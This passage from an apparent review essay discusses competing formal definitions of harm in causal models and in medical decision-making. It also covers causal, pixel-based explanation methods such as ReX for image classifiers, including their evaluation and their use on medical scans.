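Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Judged by harm alone, treating nobody would then be better than treatment 2, which saves 30 more patients in every hundred. Richens and colleagues don't judge by harm alone. On their objective, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the doctor should withhold treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. But they consider a fairly large λ appropriate for medicine, and they use 10 and 100 in the drug example. At both values no treatment scores higher than treatment 2, so the objection holds.

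Making standard care the baseline leads to a different problem. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable drug and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues point out that the doctor's action is then the same as the default action, so the measured harm is zero, although the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline is part of the question. One compares the drug with no treatment to find out whether it is harmful in itself, and the doctor's decision with the guidelines to find out whether the doctor was negligent. Researchers measuring the effect of a treatment also have to choose a comparison. Richens and colleagues take the zero to mean only that no action is harmful compared with itself.

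I find no such easy answer for a second choice that their account requires.

To handle back-up causes, Richens and colleagues let the user of the definition choose which causal paths count. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Both cases have the same equations. Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the first case, so the theft counts as a harm, but include it in the second, so the shooting does not. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeler tailor the result. The two cases support their objection, because only a moral judgment distinguishes them.

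Richens and colleagues have two main complaints. The first is that medicine does not measure harm by comparing each patient's outcome with the best available option. Trials compare a drug with a placebo or a control group. If another drug would have worked better for some patients, doctors call the first one less effective for them, not harmful. On the rival definition, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients but would harm nobody if treatment 2 left the market. Richens and colleagues accept that comparison with the best option may suit a doctor who can tell in advance how each patient will respond.

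The other complaint involves a theft. Alice hacks Bob's credit card and takes some money, and Eve, who feels sorry for him, gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started. If that is the default, his utility is not below it, and the theft did not harm him. To count the full theft as harm, the modeler would have to raise the default according to how much Alice stole. Beckers and colleagues answer that calling the theft harmful regardless of the refund confuses harm with blame. That is consistent, but it is odd that a later benefactor cancels a harm when a backup killer does not. Measuring Bob's utility before the refund would avoid this, but it would give the modeler one more choice to make.

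### The cost of computing harm

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete. A DP problem requires showing that one thing exists and another does not. Here, one must search for an alternative and a set of facts to hold fixed, and check that no smaller part of the event would suffice. For a single action the check is trivial, but the search is still hard. Computing the amount of harm is FP^NP[log n]-complete, so a program could find it by binary search over the possible amounts, using a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for NP problems. In both cases, the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables.

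Richens and colleagues conclude that the definition is unusable for most machine learning. Even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so nobody can check them all. Beckers and colleagues reply that many real questions about harm involve few variables, that policymakers can simplify larger models, and that symmetries should help. They add that the but-for test often suffices, which makes the problem much easier.

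That last shortcut has a drawback in the two-treatment example. Treatment 1 or no treatment would have saved 80% of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills, so the but-for test gives 16% for treatment 2, the same as for treatment 1. The reply is more convincing for a court that examines one crash than for a system that must compare thousands of possible actions as it runs.

Some later work on AI uses the simpler comparison between two actions. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action harms an individual if the other action would have given that individual a better outcome, even if the chosen action is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a default decision and shows that an observer can roughly infer from an AI's behaviour how much harm the AI expects its decisions to cause.

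### The dispute in precision medicine

A comparison of two actions is easier to compute, but it still requires knowing what would have happened to the same person under the other action, which nobody can observe. Statisticians disagree about whether doctors should consider that unobserved outcome. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl argue that they should, using two probabilities. The probability of benefit is the chance that a patient would recover with treatment but not without it, and the probability of harm is the chance that the patient would recover only without it. A trial can't determine either probability exactly, but it sets limits on both, and data on patients who chose their own treatment can narrow those limits.

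Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". In their example trial, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The trial shows only that the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.21, and that the probability of benefit is 0.28 higher. Dawid and Senn say the doctor doesn't need to know more. Treating everyone gives more recoveries than any rule that leads to a different decision.

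Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, also question giving harm extra weight. Withholding a treatment from someone it would kill and giving it to someone it would cure both save one life. They also argue that a doctor who picks one of two equally effective treatments meets the standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They propose calling a treatment harmful if it gives a patient lower expected utility than no treatment, given what the doctor knows about that patient. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied to objections from Mueller and Pearl, arguing that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

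Pairwise comparisons of three or more treatments can also form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud's *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) gives an example with tuberculosis patients. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, but at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The cycle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison and the comparisons count how many people are harmed but not how badly. An objective like U − λh with one fixed baseline gives each treatment a single score, so it can't produce a cycle.

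The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* treats the medical dispute as a simpler form of the one with Richens and colleagues. Beckers and colleagues read Mueller and Pearl as suggesting that a doctor should treat only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm. This rule makes withholding treatment the default action, so the objections to this baseline apply here too. Dawid and Senn's rule is the case where λ is 0, and Sarvet and Stensrud's rule extends that case to expected utility in general.

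With Dawid and Senn's numbers, if λ is 1, the doctor treats regardless of the true probability of harm. If λ is 2, the doctor treats only if that probability is below 0.14. The trial can't determine whether it is, and withholding treatment would cut recoveries from 49% to 21%. But when two treatments save equally many people, choosing the less harmful one doesn't reduce the number saved. Beckers and colleagues add that the medical dispute has been about harm to individuals, while health policy usually concerns groups, and they leave harm to groups for future work.

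## Explaining what an image classifier saw

An image classifier turns the colours of thousands of pixels into a label, such as "peacock" or "tumour". Nobody can easily trace how the pixels led to the label, and in healthcare the vendor often keeps the network secret. In her second line of work, Chockler treats the classifier as a causal model and looks for pixels that were enough to produce the label.

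### Sufficient pixel sets

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give each pixel of an image a variable. It is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking value replaces its colour. An output variable, O, is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same label as the whole image. A set of pixels E explains the label if it meets two conditions:

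- **Sufficiency.** O = 1 when only the pixels in E are visible.
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of E is sufficient.

E is then a sufficient pixel set. An image can have several such sets. In a photo of a cat, the ears and nose might form one, and the tail and hind paws another.

Halpern's general definition of explanation asks for more. It is relative to a set of contexts, and X = x explains an outcome only if setting X to x produces the outcome in all of them. In each context where X = x and the outcome both occur, some part of X = x must also belong to an actual cause of the outcome. Finally, X = x must be minimal. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, prove that the requirement about actual causes follows from the others under four assumptions:

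- The pixels don't affect one another.
- Every combination of pixel values can occur.
- The label depends directly on the pixels and nothing else.
- Some combination of pixel values would change the label.

Sufficiency and minimality are then enough, but sufficiency must still hold in every context in the set. The definition of a sufficient pixel set involves only one context, in which everything outside E is masked. Chockler and colleagues prove a narrower equivalence for this case. If the classifier gives the fully masked image a different label, E is a sufficient pixel set exactly when masking E is an actual cause of the original label's absence. Because the pixels are independent, nothing else has to be held fixed, and the test reduces to the but-for test.

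Whether an explanation holds in one context or many matters in practice. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that a classifier labeled "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photo changed the label to a young newt, but the classifier labeled the whole photo "ladybug" again.

The independence assumption is also open to question. Chockler and Halpern describe two pixels linked so that turning on the first turns off the second, and write that good explanations will need to account for such links. The 2026 paper argues in response that covering part of a photo leaves the other pixels as they were. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because they show the same object, but the classifier receives only the finished data. That seems right for a question about the classifier, but not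 for a question about how the image came about. Chockler and colleagues concede that independence may fail for models designed to learn causes.

### How ReX searches

An image with 50,000 pixels has 2^50,000 subsets. Even deciding whether one given set is a sufficient pixel set is co-NP-complete, so there is little hope of an efficient exact method. ReX approximates one by querying the classifier:

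1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles.
2. It masks different combinations of them and has the classifier label each result. This takes 14 queries, leaving out the whole image and the fully masked one.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest combination that includes the rectangle, keeps the label and has no rectangle to spare. A rectangle in no such combination gets 0.
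4. It splits the rectangles in successful combinations into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while splitting the other, then swaps them. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces have the same responsibility.
5. It spreads each piece's responsibility evenly over its pixels, starts again from another random split, and averages the results. The default is 20 splits.
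6. It ranks the pixels and reveals them on a fully masked image, highest first, until the original label returns.

(In step 3, the paper's pseudocode uses the older formula 1/(k + 1), which can give different values.)

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) shows the stages on a photo of a peacock. The averaged responsibilities form a landscape with a peak over one small part of the photo. ReX reveals pixels in descending order of responsibility until the classifier outputs "peacock", and the revealed pixels are the explanation. ReX can also find other sufficient sets of pixels in the same photo.

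In the 2026 paper's example, a person stands in front of a bus. One split gives only a crude map of responsibility. With more splits, a peak appears on each side of the person, and after 100 splits the higher peak is around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone is enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre apparently isn't.

The result always reproduces the label, because ReX checks it against the classifier. It may include a few unnecessary pixels, because the last step never removes any. The method assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. It could miss an isolated pixel that matters, for example in an image designed to fool the classifier, but Chockler and colleagues report no such case in practice. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

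### The main evaluation

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three classifiers: ResNet50, the vision transformer ViT and ConvNeXt. They used images from the standard collections ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD, and from a "Photobombing" set, in which they covered part of each ImageNet photo without changing its label.

They compared ReX with eight other tools. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the image, and RISE masks random parts of the image. KernelSHAP estimates each part's contribution with a formula from game theory. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal layers, so it doesn't work when those are inaccessible. None of these tools outputs a sufficient pixel set, so the team applied ReX's final step to each tool's pixel ranking. The table gives the average size of the resulting sets on ImageNet, as a percentage of the image.

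| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX produced the smallest sets in all 12 combinations of classifier and image collection. It is built to minimise set size, so the other measures are a fairer test.

One measure, the insertion score, tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels appear in ranked order. ReX scored highest in seven of the 12 pairings of classifier and image collection, but LIME beat it on all four collections with ViT. The paper's summary that ReX "outperforms the other tools on insertion curves" omits this result. On the Photobombing images with ResNet50, 97% of ReX's pixels lay outside the covered area, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

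The deletion score instead removes the top-ranked pixels first, and a quick fall in confidence is supposed to indicate a good ranking. ReX did worse on it than several rivals. Chockler and colleagues argue that a tool scores worse for finding more than one explanation. The argument is convenient for ReX, but a photo of a starfish supports it. ReX found four separate sufficient sets in the photo, and the classifier's confidence stays high until most of them are removed.

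ReX took about six seconds per image, including the final step. Grad-CAM took about four, most of it for the final step. RISE needed about ten seconds for its ranking alone.

None of these measures has a known right answer to compare with. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, therefore used classifiers that predict whether a logical formula is true. For each formula, they computed every input's exact degree of responsibility and compared it with the scores from each tool. When A and B are both true, changing either one alone leaves "A or B" true, so an earlier benchmark counted neither as relevant. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues count both, as in the example of the rain and the passing car.

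B-ReX adapts ReX to true-or-false inputs. On random formulae with ten inputs, its scores diverged from the exact ones by an average of 0.072, where 0 is a perfect match. On the harder, non-monotonic formulae, where making an input true can make the formula false, its accuracy was 75% for the top three inputs and 38% for the top ten. A tool based on Shapley values, the game-theoretic measure behind KernelSHAP, scored 40% and 15%. But the test took the degree of responsibility as the correct answer, and B-ReX was designed to approximate it while Shapley values were not. The results show that B-ReX approximates responsibility well, but they don't establish that responsibility is the right thing to measure.

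### Sufficient, necessary and complete

A sufficient pixel set can leave the classifier with very little confidence in its label. In Kelly and Chockler's example, ResNet50 labels a photo "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. It gives ReX's sufficient set the same label with a confidence of 0.04, which is still higher than its confidence in any other label.

They therefore define two further kinds of explanation. A set of pixels is necessary if masking it, and nothing else, changes the label. It is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both. One can also require a set to keep a given share of the original confidence. For the washbasin, a complete set reached a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole photo. Masking those pixels changed the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to exactly 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels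 until 82% of the photo was visible.

The tests used ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin, a small transformer, with three image collections. The sets of pixels that ReX found sufficient for the label averaged 4% of the image, while complete sets that matched the original confidence covered about 53%. So a small part of the image is usually enough to produce the label, but roughly half the image influences the classifier's confidence. The label the classifier gives after a complete set is masked can also help explain the original label. Without the muzzle, ResNet50 labelled a colobus monkey as a guenon, another kind of monkey, which suggests that it used the muzzle to tell the species apart.

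Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, without Chockler, used sufficient pixel sets to compare 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. The sets' average size ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt model to 25% for an Inception model. For every classifier, the sets were larger when the label was wrong. Their location also varied between classifiers. On a photo of a seashell, one ResNet used a region that didn't overlap with those the other classifiers used. The researchers suggest that the largest models' small, distinctive sets may be a sign of overfitting, where a model learns its training images too closely, but they don't test this directly.

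### Medical scans and the missing tumour

Medical scans are harder for these tools than ordinary photos. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) tested several of them on brain MRI scans and found that most of those that work without access to the network were unsuitable. ReX did as well as Grad-CAM. LIME depends on dividing the image into meaningful segments, but on these scans the segments had no medical meaning. *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) concluded that every tool it tested, including ReX, had limitations in detecting tumours.

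A negative result is even harder to explain. If the classifier labels a fully masked scan "no tumour", the set of pixels sufficient for that label is empty. ReX's ranking doesn't help either, because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so every pixel matters equally.

Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition can still explain a "no tumour" label. An explanation is a set of pixels that meets two conditions. Keeping their values must make the label very probable, and changing them, possibly along with other pixels, must be able to turn the label into "tumour". Tumours are rare in a typical population, so nearly every scan with a given pixel value is negative, and almost any single pixel would qualify. Chockler and Halpern therefore take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and require both conditions to hold with a probability close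 to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

Another option is to consider only the most suspicious regions, as a radiologist might when defending a negative finding to a colleague. If the minimum tumour size is known, an even simpler option is a net of pixels that can't belong to a tumour, spaced too closely for one to fit between them.

Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, turned the idea into a tool called nito. Nito computes a template in advance from the classifier and its dataset, then only has to project the template onto each new scan. They tried it on several medical datasets of solid tumours.

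*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), by Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues including Beckers and Chockler, describes a program that looks for a small change that would make a classifier label a healthy-looking scan as diseased. The program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased and takes the pixel values from that scan's sufficient or complete explanation. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy-looking scan towards those values, a step at a time, until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. A doctor can choose where to place the rectangle.

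The team tested the method on 560 brain images and 277 images of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative. Using complete explanations, the method changed the label for 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images within a fairly tight limit on visual difference. Two rival methods based on image generators needed much larger changes. With a looser limit, they succeeded on more of the skin images than the new method did, but often by replacing much of the picture.

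The altered scans need not look like real disease. If a change that no doctor would recognise as a tumour flips the label, the team counts that as a discovery about the classifier. The method needs a varied set of diseased scans. The team has not yet tested whether doctors find the results useful.

### What a pixel set can reveal

The clearest safety use is catching a classifier that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. If it correctly reports a tumour but the sufficient pixel set lies outside the brain, there is less reason to trust its next answer. A set that lies in plausible tissue shows a doctor where to look first. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) adds that finding several sets per image can expose subtle errors that a single set would miss.

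The main evaluation of ReX is an awkward fit for safety checks, because it rates a tool higher when more of the pixels it picks out fall inside an outline that a person drew around the object. With ResNet50 on VOC2012, 64% of ReX's pixels did, about twice the share for any rival. The score doesn't show whether the other 36% are needless pixels, which would be ReX's fault, or evidence that the classifier relies on the background, which a safety check is meant to find.

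Even a perfect pixel set shows only which part of the scan was enough for the classifier to label it "tumour". The tumour may be elsewhere, or the patient may not have one. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) separates the technical problem of opening a black box from the ethical risks of using one in medicine, and ReX addresses only the technical problem.

Masking also may not reveal how a classifier treats an intact image, because classifiers rarely train on pictures that are 95% blank. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of 15 classifiers that virtually every image ReX creates differs from the training data. They reply that classifiers still label these images sensibly, and that the resulting pixel sets nearly always overlap with the object. They also say that the size of a set seems to indicate how well a classifier handles masked images. But that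 weakens the comparison between classifiers, because a large set could mean either that a classifier needs more evidence or that it handles blank areas poorly.

The result also depends on the masking value. ReX's default is 0, applied after the image has been prepared for the classifier, so masked pixels aren't necessarily black. A set that is sufficient against this background may not be sufficient against another. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow for several backgrounds, including other photos, and a set that is sufficient against all of them is a stronger explanation, but they used only 0 in their experiments.

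Finally, each explanation covers one output. A hundred reassuring pixel sets reveal little about how the classifier will handle the next scan, particularly if it comes from a different machine or hospital. Averages over many images, as in the comparison of 15 classifiers, can show general tendencies but don't establish a rule that the classifier follows.

By 2024, Chockler had not yet met her goal of extending these methods to language models. The CHAI Hub has since supported *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), which applies causal models to systems that can give different answers to the same prompt. The 2026 paper lists plans to extend ReX to tables, time series, spectroscopy and the object detectors in self-driving cars, but not to text.
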